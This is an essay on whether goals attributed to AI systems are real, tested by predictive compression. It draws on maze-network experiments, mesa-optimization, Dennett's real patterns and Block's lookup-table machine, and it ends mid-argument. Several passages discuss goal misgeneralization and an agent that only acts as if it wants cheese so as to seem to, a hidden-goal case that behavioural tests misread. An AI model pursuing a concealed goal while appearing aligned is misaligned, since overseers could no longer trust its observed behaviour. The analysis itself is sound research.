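# Predictive compression as a test of whether an attributed goal is real

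## Fitted goals and operative goals

Under the compression test, a system's goal is real if attributing it gives a shorter or more accurate description of the system's behaviour. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that anything an observer can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent really does have beliefs and desires. Researchers in artificial intelligence later put the idea into mathematical form, partly to apply it to neural networks. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers that training adjusts. No engineer writes a goal into those numbers, yet people who work with trained networks often describe them as pursuing one, and it isn't obvious what would make such a description true.

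### A mouse in a maze

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to steer a mouse through computer-generated mazes towards a piece of cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, took one of these networks, trained only on mazes with the cheese in the top right corner region, and ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese could be elsewhere. Each of these mazes had a square where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

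The goal "reach the cheese" predicts the mouse's moves fairly well. Mini and colleagues did better by adding three distances for each maze: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the point where the routes split to the cheese, and the number of steps from that point to the cheese. A simple statistical rule based on these distances predicted 82.4% of the outcomes. The researchers concluded that the network pursues more than one goal depending on the maze, and that cheese draws the mouse more strongly when it is visually close.

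Which goal, if any, inside the network produces the moves is a separate question, and answering it requires examining the network's internals. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels with high values at the cheese's location. They then replaced the values in these channels with values from a different maze. The swap changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer to a large positive value also often made the mouse head for the matching part of the maze.

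This is decent evidence that something inside the network represents the cheese's position and helps cause the choice. But the edits redirected the mouse only some of the time, and moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing the channels, which suggests that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that Mini and colleagues didn't find.

### Two notions of a goal

Keeping the two questions apart requires four terms. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that maps what a system has observed to what it does. The maze network's policy assigns a probability to each move at each square. A utility function scores outcomes, and it can state a goal, for example by assigning 1 to reaching the cheese and 0 to anything else. A reward function does the same for individual steps. A planner is the procedure, rational or not, that turns a utility or reward function into a policy.

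Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which credits Ng and Russell with introducing the problem, describes its most basic form as finding the reward function that makes a given policy optimal in a known environment. This requires an assumption about how the agent plans. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) accordingly describes the method as inverting a model of the observed agent's planning algorithm.

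A system's fitted goal is the goal that best predicts its observed behaviour. An operative goal is one encoded in the system's internal workings that causes its choices. Every system has a fitted goal, even if that goal predicts poorly, but a system may have no operative goal.

In alignment research, the contrast comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is itself such a search, through possible networks, and the network it finds might also be an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer. Its mesa-objective is the objective "actively being used" in its search. They distinguish this from the behavioural objective, "the objective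 which appears to be optimized by the system's behavior", which they propose to define as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates the difference between a mesa-objective and a behavioural objective with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but it has no mesa-objective because it runs no search. It does have at least a trivial behavioural objective, which assigns 1 to whatever the cap actually does and 0 to everything else.

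"Fitted goal" and "behavioural objective" mean the same thing. "Operative goal" is somewhat wider than "mesa-objective" because it doesn't require a search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives enough structure to expect a coherent objective, but admit in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the kind of optimization that worries them. The wider term is useful for cases like the maze network. Eleven of its channels carry information about the cheese's position that influences its choice of move, but Mini and colleagues' edits don't show that it compares routes.

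The phrase "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" doesn't specify which planner to assume or what to do when several reward functions fit, as they nearly always do. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the observed one, and rescaling a reward changes no behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that two substantively different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the problem remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Defining a fitted goal therefore requires a rule for choosing among the goals that fit, such as counting bits.

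### Description length

The description length of a record is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis plus the number needed to state the record given that hypothesis. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that probabilities and bits are interchangeable here because every probability distribution has a code that uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for an event of probability $p$. A fair coin flip takes 1 bit, an event of probability 1/8 takes 3, and an event that was certain to happen takes none. A record therefore takes few bits to state given a hypothesis that assigns it high probability.

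Take a mouse that has made 100 choices between left and right. With no hypothesis, each choice costs 1 bit and the record costs 100. Now suppose that "it goes towards the cheese" accounts for 95 of the choices. A two-part code first states the goal and then lists the exceptions:

- The goal costs 10 bits, if sender and receiver have agreed beforehand on a list of 1,024 equally likely goals.
- The number of exceptions could be anything from 0 to 100, so stating it costs $\log_2 101$, or about 6.7 bits.
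- There are 75,287,520 ways to pick 5 choices out of 100, so saying which five were exceptions costs about 26.2 bits.

$$10 + \log_2 101 + \log_2 \binom{100}{5} \approx 43 \text{ bits}$$

Anyone who has these 43 bits and knows where the cheese was each time can rebuild the whole record. Calculating directly from the probability rule gives nearly the same figure. If the hypothesis assigns 95% probability to the turn towards the cheese, each of the 95 successes takes about 0.07 bits and each of the 5 failures about 4.3. The choices then take 29 bits, and adding the bits that specify the goal and the success rate brings the total to 45.

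The two-part code saves fewer bits as exceptions increase. With 28 exceptions it takes just under 99 bits, and with 29 it is slightly longer than the plain record, so including the goal no longer shortens the description.

Counting bits also rules out empty goals. A constant reward takes very few bits to state, but it makes left as good as right at every junction, so the record still takes 100 bits to encode. The bottle cap's objective, applied to the mouse, is "do exactly what was done." It predicts every choice, but stating it requires listing all 100 choices.

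The real maze network's behavior compresses less well than the invented mouse's. If one codes successes and failures at their average rate, "reach the cheese" needs about 0.86 bits per maze at 71.4% accuracy, and the rule with three distances needs about 0.67 bits at 82.4%. Over 5,000 mazes the longer rule saves nearly 1,000 bits, which should be well over the extra bits needed to state it, so by this measure the context-dependent description is the better one. It is less clear whether a formula with three distances still states a goal, since it could also be read as a device model, a direct mapping from inputs to outputs that mentions no goal.

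MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that inverse reinforcement learning is used to identify which goal a system is optimizing, while they measure how far the system can be seen as optimizing a goal. Counting bits bears on both questions, since the shortest description identifies the goal and the number of bits saved measures how much attributing that goal helps.

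Grünwald warns that the code must be fixed before anyone sees the data, because afterwards one can always design a code in which the observed record is simply "1". With a code fixed in advance, a saving is hard to get by luck. If the mouse's 100 choices were fair coin flips, the chance of saving more than 57 bits would be below one in $10^{17}$. A saving that large is overwhelming evidence against coin flipping, but it is no evidence against a rival goal that predicts the same choices.

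The other warning is that the 10 bits used to name the goal depend on a partly arbitrary choice of code. There is a principled way to choose the code for the data once a hypothesis is given, but the same hypothesis can be short in one code for hypotheses and long in another. If the agreed list had put the cheese goal so far down that naming it took 70 bits, the total would have been about 103 bits and there would have been no compression. Between any two general-purpose programming languages, the difference in a hypothesis's length is at most a constant, so it becomes negligible with enough data, though it may still matter with small samples.

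### Sign of a goal, or the goal itself

If the 43-bit description is the best available, one could draw either of two conclusions. The evidence claim is that successful compression is evidence that the mouse has the goal of reaching cheese. The constitutive claim, which is much stronger, is that having the goal consists in successful compression.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, asserts the stronger claim about beliefs and desires together. His "intentional strategy" is to treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Any system that this strategy predicts well is, he says, "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He contrasts this strategy's two rival backgrounds, realism and interpretationism. A realist likens having a belief to having a virus, an internal fact about which outsiders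 make educated guesses. Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well, and in its unqualified form it likens having a belief to having style or talent. Dennett combines parts of both views, holding that belief is a perfectly objective matter but that only the success of the predictive strategy can confirm it.

MacDermott and colleagues state Dennett's view more cautiously, as an account of when we are justified in ascribing mental states. Someone could accept this account and hold only the evidence claim, because good evidence also justifies an ascription.

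Under the evidence claim, the fitted goal is evidence of the operative goal. That evidence may be very reliable, but it can mislead, so it makes sense to check by looking inside the network. The two goals could differ no matter how many bits the fitted goal saves.

The constitutive claim could close that gap. If having the goal just is being compressible in this way, there is no further fact about the goal that the fitted goal could fail to match. The eleven channels would still help explain how the network comes to have its goal, but they would not be grounds for rejecting the goal fitted to its behaviour. The mathematics of description length does not require the constitutive claim. Grünwald counts it as an advantage of the method that its results have a clear meaning whether or not any "true" model underlies the data. The mathematics can therefore show that the cheese goal gives the shortest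 description, but concluding that the mouse has that goal and no other requires a further philosophical premise.

### Same record, different conduct

The gap between fitted and operative goals matters because it can show up in behaviour. Suppose two programs have each made 100 choices in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner. One has a mechanism that locates the cheese and heads for it, while the other's mechanism just heads for the corner. Their records are identical, including five choices that fit neither goal. If "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" each take 10 bits to name, describing either record takes 43 bits with either goal, so even a careful count can't show which program has which goal. But if someone then moves the cheese to the bottom left, the programs go in opposite directions.

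Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example, a maze task in which every door during training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score until the doors are blue and some other object is red. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls situations in which two goals recommend roughly the same behaviour "non-distinguishing". If a record contains only such situations, attributing a goal can save any number of bits in describing it without settling which of the two goals the system has. The concern is how the system behaves off-distribution, in kinds of situations that the record did not contain. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system stays competent there but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

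The right response for a defender of the constitutive claim depends on which behaviour the compression is supposed to cover. If it covers only the observed record, the two programs had the same goal until the cheese moved. That is hard to believe, since they were built differently and would behave differently as soon as it moved. If the compression also covers what each program would do in other mazes, they had different goals all along, and the constitutive claim survives. This closes the gap between behaviour and mechanism but leaves a gap between observed and possible behaviour, because nobody has a record of everything the programs would do.

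Observing the agent in more varied environments narrows this second gap. Cao and colleagues prove that, for a class of problems in which the agent's choices are partly random in a known way, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant. Their proof assumes that a single reward underlies all the demonstrations, which is a large assumption for the maze network because it seems to switch between seeking the cheese and seeking the corner.

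*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that there is no need to single out one reward function if all the plausible ones lead to the same outcome in a given application. If a mouse will only ever find cheese in the top right corner, it makes no practical difference whether its goal is to reach the cheese or the corner.

When the difference between the two goals affects predictions, Hubinger and colleagues expect the mesa-objective to be the better guide, because a mesa-optimizer computes its behaviour directly from it. This seems generally right, but it depends on the rest of the system still working in the new conditions. A program might plan its route to the cheese using an internal map learned from one kind of maze. In another kind of maze the map could be wrong, and the program would walk into walls. Its operative goal would be unchanged,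 but someone who knew only that goal would predict its moves badly.

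## Dennett's argument that a pattern is real when it compresses data

The constitutive claim needs a philosophical defence, and Dennett supplied much of it. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), and again in *True Believers*, he distinguished three ways of predicting a thing's behaviour, which he calls stances. The physical stance relies on the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. People taking the design stance ignore the make-up and assume that the thing will do what it is for, as when they read an alarm clock's dial and expect it to ring at seven. People taking the intentional stance, which is the basis of his intentional strategy, treat the thing as a rational agent.

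The physical, design and intentional stances can all predict a chess computer's moves. An engineer could trace its currents and a programmer could step through its code, but an opponent usually does best to ask which move would be good for the computer. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) ranks physical predictions as more accurate than design predictions, and design predictions as more accurate than intentional ones. But the more accurate predictions take more calculation, usually more than anyone can do.

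If attributing goals is a cheap approximation, the goals might be no more than a convenient fiction. Dennett argues otherwise, and his argument comes down to four steps:

1. Prediction works only where there is some pattern to exploit.
2. A pattern in some data is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than the bit map, which records every item one by one.
3. Attributing beliefs and desires lets people predict one another reliably and at very little cost.
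4. So these attributions pick out a real pattern in what people do.

The constitutive claim also requires that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than showing this pattern. Dennett argues for this mainly by analogy. His stated aim is to show that a "mild realism" about mental states is quite possibly right, because a parallel view is demonstrably right in simpler cases. His argument therefore depends heavily on how closely those cases resemble a creature with a goal.

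### Bar code

Dennett's simplest case is a set of six black-and-white pictures, which he calls frames A to F. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. One program printed them all, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones along every row, starting with black. This makes five black bars, a pattern Dennett calls bar code. The program also reversed some of the dots at random, and the frames differ only in the amount of this noise.

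The bit map of a frame takes 900 bits. The alternative is to send "bar code, with the following exceptions" and then identify the exceptions. If each dot has probability $p$ of being an exception, the most efficient code needs on average

$$900\,\bigl[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr] \text{ bits}$$

to identify them. With Dennett's noise ratios, this gives:

| Frame | Noise ratio | Expected exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Saving before stating the pattern |
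|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

Stating bar code itself also takes some bits, perhaps 30 in a code suited to striped pictures. With those included, the description of frame D takes only about 100 bits. The description of frame E is still shorter than its bit map, but it would not be in a code where stating bar code took more than 77 bits. The description of frame F is slightly longer than its bit map, and nobody looking at the frame can see any bars. Dennett thinks it borders on self-contradiction to say that F contains bar code but that the pattern is indiscernible, because a pattern is by definition something that an observer could in principle recognise.

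Dennett's wording suggests listing the exceptions by dot number ("dots 57, 88, ..."), which would be a poor code for most of the frames. A number between 1 and 900 takes about 9.8 bits. The nine exceptions in frame D therefore take only 88 bits, but the 225 in frame A would take about 2,200, far more than the bit map. So frame A shows a real pattern only if some other description is shorter than the bit map. Dennett's definition requires only that such a description exist, even if nobody ever finds it.

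The definition draws on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's account of randomness, in which a series is random if the smallest algorithm that can specify it to a computer has about as many bits as the series itself. Dennett adds that a series has a pattern exactly when it isn't random in this sense. This is awkward for his own frames, because their noise came from a pseudo-random number generator, a short routine that produces the same random-looking digits whenever it starts from the same value. Anyone with the routine and the starting value could reproduce the noise exactly, so by Chaitin's definition even frame F may well have a pattern, and a much larger frame made in the same way certainly would. The figures in the table hold for someone who doesn't have the generator.

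Dennett argues that a name for a frame has to belong to a general system that could name any frame. Otherwise the single letter "F" would beat all of these descriptions, since it identifies frame F in very few bits. There are $2^{900}$ possible frames, so a system with a name for each needs names up to 900 bits long, and naming a frame no longer saves bits. For the same reason, a code fixed in advance rarely saves much by luck, because there are far fewer short descriptions than things to describe.

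Observers still matter in Dennett's account, though they don't create the patterns. If someone rewrites frame B with one symbol for every four dots, the bars are no longer visible, because ten is not a multiple of four. The data are the same and compress just as well. Observers also differ in what they want from a description. Frames A and C have different exceptions, but to someone who doesn't care which dots are wrong, both show "bar code with 25% noise". People usually attribute goals in this way. A person who says that a mouse is after the cheese expects some wrong turns and doesn't list them.

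### A chess player made of cells

A printed picture doesn't change, so Dennett moves on to the Game of Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is at the next tick. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on. Otherwise it will be off. Anyone who knows the state of the grid can use this rule to predict every later state perfectly.

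Larger objects also appear on the grid. A glider is a group of five cells that changes shape over four ticks and ends up one cell further along a diagonal. An eater is a group that can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Predicting what gliders and eaters will do is much quicker than calculating every cell, but riskier, since stray debris can wreck either. One could in principle use parts like these to build a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. William Poundstone, whom Dennett quotes, estimated that a self-reproducing version would take about $10^{13}$ cells. At one millimetre per cell, the screen would be three kilometres across.

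Dennett supposes that such a machine is playing chess against itself. To an uninformed observer, it would look like a meaningless haze. An observer who worked out which streams of gliders stand for which chess moves could predict the next stream by asking which move would be best. Otherwise, by Dennett's estimate, the observer would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, or very roughly $10^{18}$ cell updates.

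In this example, every cell is visible, the rule is known and nothing happens by chance, yet attributing the goal of winning still saves an enormous amount of work. The attribution's usefulness therefore can't come from ignorance of the physical facts. This is a good answer to someone who thinks that people talk about goals only because they can't see the mechanism.

The example supports the constitutive claim much less. The machine runs an ordinary chess program, and such programs normally contain a procedure for scoring positions, so it probably has an operative goal as well as a fitted one. Even the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought beliefs were real only if the brain contained matching structures, could accept everything Dennett says about the machine.

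Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, finds the Game of Life misleading for a different reason. Gliders and eaters show up in only one kind of data, the states of the cells, whereas scientists usually accept an object once independent kinds of evidence agree on it. Physicists and chemists, for example, universally accepted atoms only after evidence from many domains agreed, including separate measurements of Avogadro's number. By this standard, a goal that compressed a single record of behaviour would still need support from other, independent kinds of evidence.

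### Fewer bits and less calculation

A pattern saves bits in Dennett's example of the frames and calculation in his example of the Game of Life. Ladyman mentions both savings, the compression of data and the reduction of information processing, but Dennett moves from one to the other without noting the change, even though a pattern can provide one without the other.

Suppose the chess machine runs for 300,000 ticks. A bit map of its whole history would take $10^{13}$ bits per tick, or about $3\times10^{18}$ in all. But the starting layout takes at most $10^{13}$ bits, and the rule takes only 18, one for each combination of a cell's current state (on or off) and its number of live neighbours (0 to 8). Together they reproduce the entire history exactly. Adding "it is trying to win at chess" saves a great deal of calculation, but it doesn't shorten this description, except perhaps by helping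 to describe the starting layout.

If the record contains only the moves, the goal does save bits. Dennett remarks that the intentional stance can usually eliminate only about ninety percent of the legal moves in chess. If the player always chooses from the remaining moves, with each equally likely, this saves $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits per move, and about 130 bits over forty moves.

Whether attributing a particular goal to a particular machine compresses the data depends on what the record includes and what the describer already knows. The same is true of trained networks. Someone who has all the numbers inside the maze network can compute the probability of each move exactly, so attributing the cheese goal saves them only calculation, while it saves bits for someone who has seen only the mouse's moves. Description length measures bits, so a defender of the compression test who wants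 to count saved calculation needs a second measure.

### Jones, Brown and Ella

Dennett illustrates compression with two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones relies on bar code at the noise level of frame E, so he is wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and his pattern is much more complicated but wrong only 5% of the time. Both get rich by allowing for their own error rates when they choose odds.

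If a gambler bets on each dot at even odds and always stakes the fraction of his money that makes it grow fastest, then in the long run his average number of doublings per bet equals the number of bits his pattern saves per dot. Jones would double his money about every 12 dots and Brown about every 1.4.

Brown says that his pattern is more real than Jones's. Jones replies that his own pattern takes far less work, leaves him time to make more bets, and would have bankrupted him if it were an illusion. Dennett considers both patterns real and the choice between them a practical trade-off.

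Counting bits would be less neutral between Brown's pattern and Jones's. Listing the exceptions in 900 dots takes about 258 bits with Brown's pattern and 823 with Jones's. Brown's description is therefore shorter unless his pattern takes some 566 more bits to state, and even then it would be shorter on a long enough series. Jones can defend his pattern as real, since it gives a shorter description than the bit map, but he can defend it as the best description only by appealing to how much calculation each pattern requires.

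There may still be an objective basis for accepting both patterns. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, Bédard and Bergeron (2022) plot how many bits the rest of the data needs against the number of bits allowed for stating the pattern. They take several sudden drops in this curve as a sign that the data has several levels of structure. Jones's pattern could sit at one drop and Brown's at a later one.

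In the harder case, Jones and Brown have rival interpretations of the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella, which agree in general shape but not in every detail. Sometimes both predict her behaviour correctly, and sometimes both get it wrong. When they disagree, sometimes Jones is right and sometimes Brown is, and neither can find a pattern in these results that would help him improve. One of the disagreements could matter a great deal, because Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones does not.

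Even if Ella does kill herself, Dennett argues, Brown did not necessarily have the better interpretation. Jones can count the failed prediction as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett rejects the comparison because Jones and Brown disagree about what will happen, which the two scales never do. He thinks two interpretations could attribute substantially different beliefs to Ella and both be reliable over the long run, and no deeper fact would establish that one of them described her real beliefs.

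Dennett rejects an interpretation when its defender has to keep inventing excuses, for example that Ella thought the gun was unloaded because she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. He also concedes that in the last moments before the act the evidence would shift sharply towards Brown, and that someone with enough detail might have predicted the act earlier. But he says that anyone who uses such detail has left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance.

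To illustrate this tie, suppose Jones and Brown each predict the same 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes. They agree on 840, and both are wrong on 20 of these. They disagree on the other 160, and each is right on 80. Each is therefore right 900 times, and the record takes about 469 bits to encode given either interpretation. If the interpretations are equally long, the compression test can't separate them.

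But someone who consulted both interpretations could encode the record in only about 296 bits, because the predictions are very reliable when Jones and Brown agree and no better than chance when they don't. If adding the second interpretation takes fewer than 173 bits, the shortest of these descriptions uses both. It isn't clear what beliefs this description attributes to Ella, since it gives only even odds wherever Jones and Brown disagree. So the best compression of a person's behaviour might not be a single coherent set of beliefs and desires.

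The constitutive claim closes the gap between the fitted goal and the real one, but it also means that two different goals can be equally real, so there may be no single correct goal. This is more serious than the tie between the cheese and the corner, which moving the cheese would break. In Ella's case, Dennett supposes that the tie would remain even after all her behaviour was taken into account. The indeterminacy concerns only the interpretation. There is still a fact about what Ella will do, and someone who badly needed to know it would have good reason to look at the physical detail that Jones and Brown both treat as noise.

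### Too many patterns

Jones and Brown describe only two patterns, but many more count as real if a pattern's description need only be shorter than the bit map. Frame D, for example, could also be described as nine black dots followed by eleven white. This description gets the last dot of every bar wrong, which is fifty dots across all the rows. With the noise, there are about 58 exceptions, which take about 310 bits to identify. The nine-dot pattern is therefore real by Dennett's definition, although the printing program never used it. In the same way, "reach the square next to the cheese" would compress a mouse's record almost as well as "reach the cheese".

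In *What do patterns in empirical data tell us* (2009), the philosopher of science James McAllister argues that every data set contains every possible pattern, because one can write any string of numbers as the sum of any other string and a remainder, and call the remainder noise. In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026), he uses this argument against Dennett and concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

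McAllister argues that the amount of noise can't distinguish real patterns from the rest. Oceanographers find several patterns in measurements of sea level. The largest is a bulge that makes the sea about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which they attribute to the earth's rotation. They also find large hills and valleys, such as a difference of about 150 metres between the sea around Iceland and the sea around Sri Lanka, which they attribute to uneven gravity. They attribute smaller variations, such as a difference of 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal, to causes such as tides, currents and wind. These patterns leave very different amounts of the data unexplained, yet oceanographers take all of them seriously. Any cut-off, such as 10% noise, would be a convention, and McAllister denies that a convention can determine what exists.

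This shows that real patterns can be numerous and noisy, which Dennett already accepts, but not that every pattern passes his test. If the proposed "pattern" in frame D is a random picture of 900 dots, stating it takes about 900 bits, and listing where it differs from the frame takes about 900 more. The result is about twice as long as the bit map, and nearly all of the $2^{900}$ possible patterns would fail in the same way. The length of the bit map is also not an arbitrary threshold, as 10% would be, although the choice of code can shift it a little.

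McAllister has a separate argument against economy of description. Suppose that a real cause produces pattern P in an experiment, and that P gives the shortest description of the data. An experimenter could then rearrange the other causes to produce new data that a bogus pattern Q compresses better, even though the cause of P is still operating. But if the experimenter had to rearrange causes to get this result, Q has a cause in the new data too, and it's hard to see why it is still bogus. The argument does show that the best compressor of one data set needn't be the best compressor of another.

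McAllister, unlike Dennett, also requires a real pattern to be evidence of a structure in the world that caused it. This is close to the evidence claim, under which a fitted goal is evidence of an operative goal. Dennett allows that a pattern can arise from the combined effect of very many small processes, none of which has the pattern's shape. McAllister's objection therefore threatens the evidence claim more than it threatens Dennett's view. If many goals compress a record, the success of any one of them is weak evidence that it is the operative goal.

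### Ruling out redundant patterns

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to stop real patterns from multiplying by adding a requirement of non-redundancy, under which one should accept all and only the patterns needed to reconstruct the data completely. Under their formal definition, a real pattern must be "projectible", meaning roughly that one can use it to calculate unobserved cases. It must also carry information about some data in an encoding with less "logical depth" than the bit map, and there must be no real pattern of lower depth from which one can already calculate those data. Logical depth is the number of steps a computer needs to produce a string from its shortest program. Ladyman and Ross therefore compare encodings by the amount of calculation they require, whereas Dennett compares descriptions of his frames by their length in bits.

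In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez restate Ladyman and Ross's definition of a real pattern in bits and show that it still lets in redundant patterns. $K(D)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data $D$, and $K(D\mid P)$ is the length of the shortest program that does so given $P$ as input. On Suñé and Martínez's reading, the definition counts $P$ as real if $P$ carries some information about $D$ and no simpler pattern is enough to reconstruct all of $D$.

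The counterexample starts with three random strings of 200 megabytes each, joined into a 600-megabyte string $A$. The data $D$ consists of two copies of $A$. The first of the three strings, $A_1$, is a real pattern in $D$, since anyone who has it needs only about 400 more megabytes to rebuild the data. Attaching 200 megabytes of irrelevant noise to $A_1$ produces a string $Q$ that carries the same information about $D$ as $A_1$ does. At 400 megabytes, $Q$ is still shorter than anything that could reconstruct $D$ completely, so no simpler pattern disqualifies it. $Q$ therefore counts as real under the definition, even though half of it has nothing to do with the data.

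To repair this, Suñé and Martínez compare patterns directly. A pattern $Q$ is dispensable for $D$ if there is another pattern $P$ such that

$$K(D\mid P,Q)=K(D\mid P)\quad\text{and}\quad K(P)<K(Q).$$

In words, $P$ is simpler than $Q$, and someone who already has $P$ gains no information from $Q$. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one data set and is not dispensable for that data set. This rules out the padded string, since $A_1$ gives the same information and is simpler. It also rules out the nine-dot bars in frame D, which add no information for anyone who already has bar code, provided that bar code is at least slightly simpler to state.

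The repair gives a stranger result for the two programs from the previous section that always found the cheese in the top right corner. If "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" each take exactly 10 bits, neither goal is dispensable for the record. If "reach the corner" took 9 bits, "reach the cheese" would become dispensable, even for the program that really does locate cheese, although neither program would have changed. The cheese goal could still count as real if it were indispensable for a record in which the cheese moved, because the definition requires only one such data set. But Suñé and Martínez admit that this condition is easy to exploit, since two copies of any random string make a data set in which that string counts as a real pattern. They therefore require data from actual empirical research, but leave open exactly what qualifies.

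None of this removes Dennett's indeterminacy. Brown's and Jones's interpretations of Ella each help to predict some behaviour that the other gets wrong, so someone who has one still gains from adding the other. Comparing goals with a stronger alternative than the bit map, such as a good device model, might eliminate weak attributions, but it would not decide between two equally strong ones.

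## Thought experiments in which the same behaviour has different mechanisms

In every version so far, the compression test compares descriptions of a record and ignores what produced it. The mechanism objection is that this omits something essential to having a goal. It has five steps:

1. Two systems can behave alike in every possible situation although only one of them contains anything that plays the part of the goal.
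2. Attributing the goal then saves exactly as many bits for one system as for the other.
3. So if having the goal consisted in that saving, both systems would have it.
4. But only the system with the mechanism has it.
5. So having a goal does not consist in the compression of behaviour.

The objection needs a pair of different systems that would behave the same in every situation. The cheese-seeking and corner-seeking programs do not qualify, because they behave differently when the cheese is moved. The objection is also compatible with the evidence claim, since a fitted goal could be excellent evidence of an operative goal if such pairs are rare. A defender of the constitutive claim has to reject the objection's fourth step, and philosophers have devised several cases that make this hard.

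### Block's conversation machine

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers first list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. English has finitely many words, so the list is finite. To give the replies a consistent personality, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

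Block's machine replies sensibly to anything the judge might type, but it does so only by searching a list. Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. But he adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, so the decisive fact is its elementary processing.

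Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He rules out only certain kinds of processing and doesn't claim to know what all the acceptable kinds have in common, so in his view Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could still be intelligent.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers a rough estimate of $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences. An hour of conversation at 100 sentences an hour would then have $10^{1500}$ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, because his target is a view about what intelligence is. The reply works equally well against the constitutive claim, which is a view about what having a goal is. It doesn't work against the evidence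 claim, because anyone who meets a fluent talker can be sure that it isn't searching a list of that size.

At a conference in 1978, Dennett responded to an earlier version of the paper by proposing that sensible replies show intelligence only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the computation needed. As Block points out, this is a condition on internal processing, so it concedes his point that behaviour alone does not settle whether something is intelligent. He also thinks the condition is hard to state. If a system only has to postpone the explosion, a cut-down version of his machine might qualify, but if it must avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might not.

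### From intelligence to goals

Block's machine concerns intelligence. He thinks older arguments already defeat any behavioural definition of beliefs and desires. One, from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, is that a desire has no characteristic behaviour of its own, since someone who wants an ice cream will take the cone only if he knows what it is and doesn't mind owing a favour. This does little to weaken Dennett's view, because he attributes beliefs and desires together.

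The perfect actor is a harder case for the compression test. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but have no disposition to show it, and we can also imagine people who feel no pain but always behave as if they did. Similarly, an agent might act in every situation as though it wanted cheese because it wants to seem to want cheese. "Reach the cheese" predicts this agent's behaviour as well as its operative goal does and is shorter to state, so the compression test would select the wrong goal.

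A lookup table can also imitate an agent with a goal, and here the table need not be impossibly large. Take mazes of 25 rooms in a five-by-five grid, with 40 places where a wall could separate neighbouring rooms. That gives $2^{40}$ layouts, and there are 600 ways to put a mouse and some cheese in different rooms. One machine works out a shortest route to the cheese and takes the first step. The other looks up its move in a table that someone filled in by recording what the route-finder does in each arrangement:

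$$2^{40}\times 600 \approx 6.6\times10^{14}\text{ entries}$$

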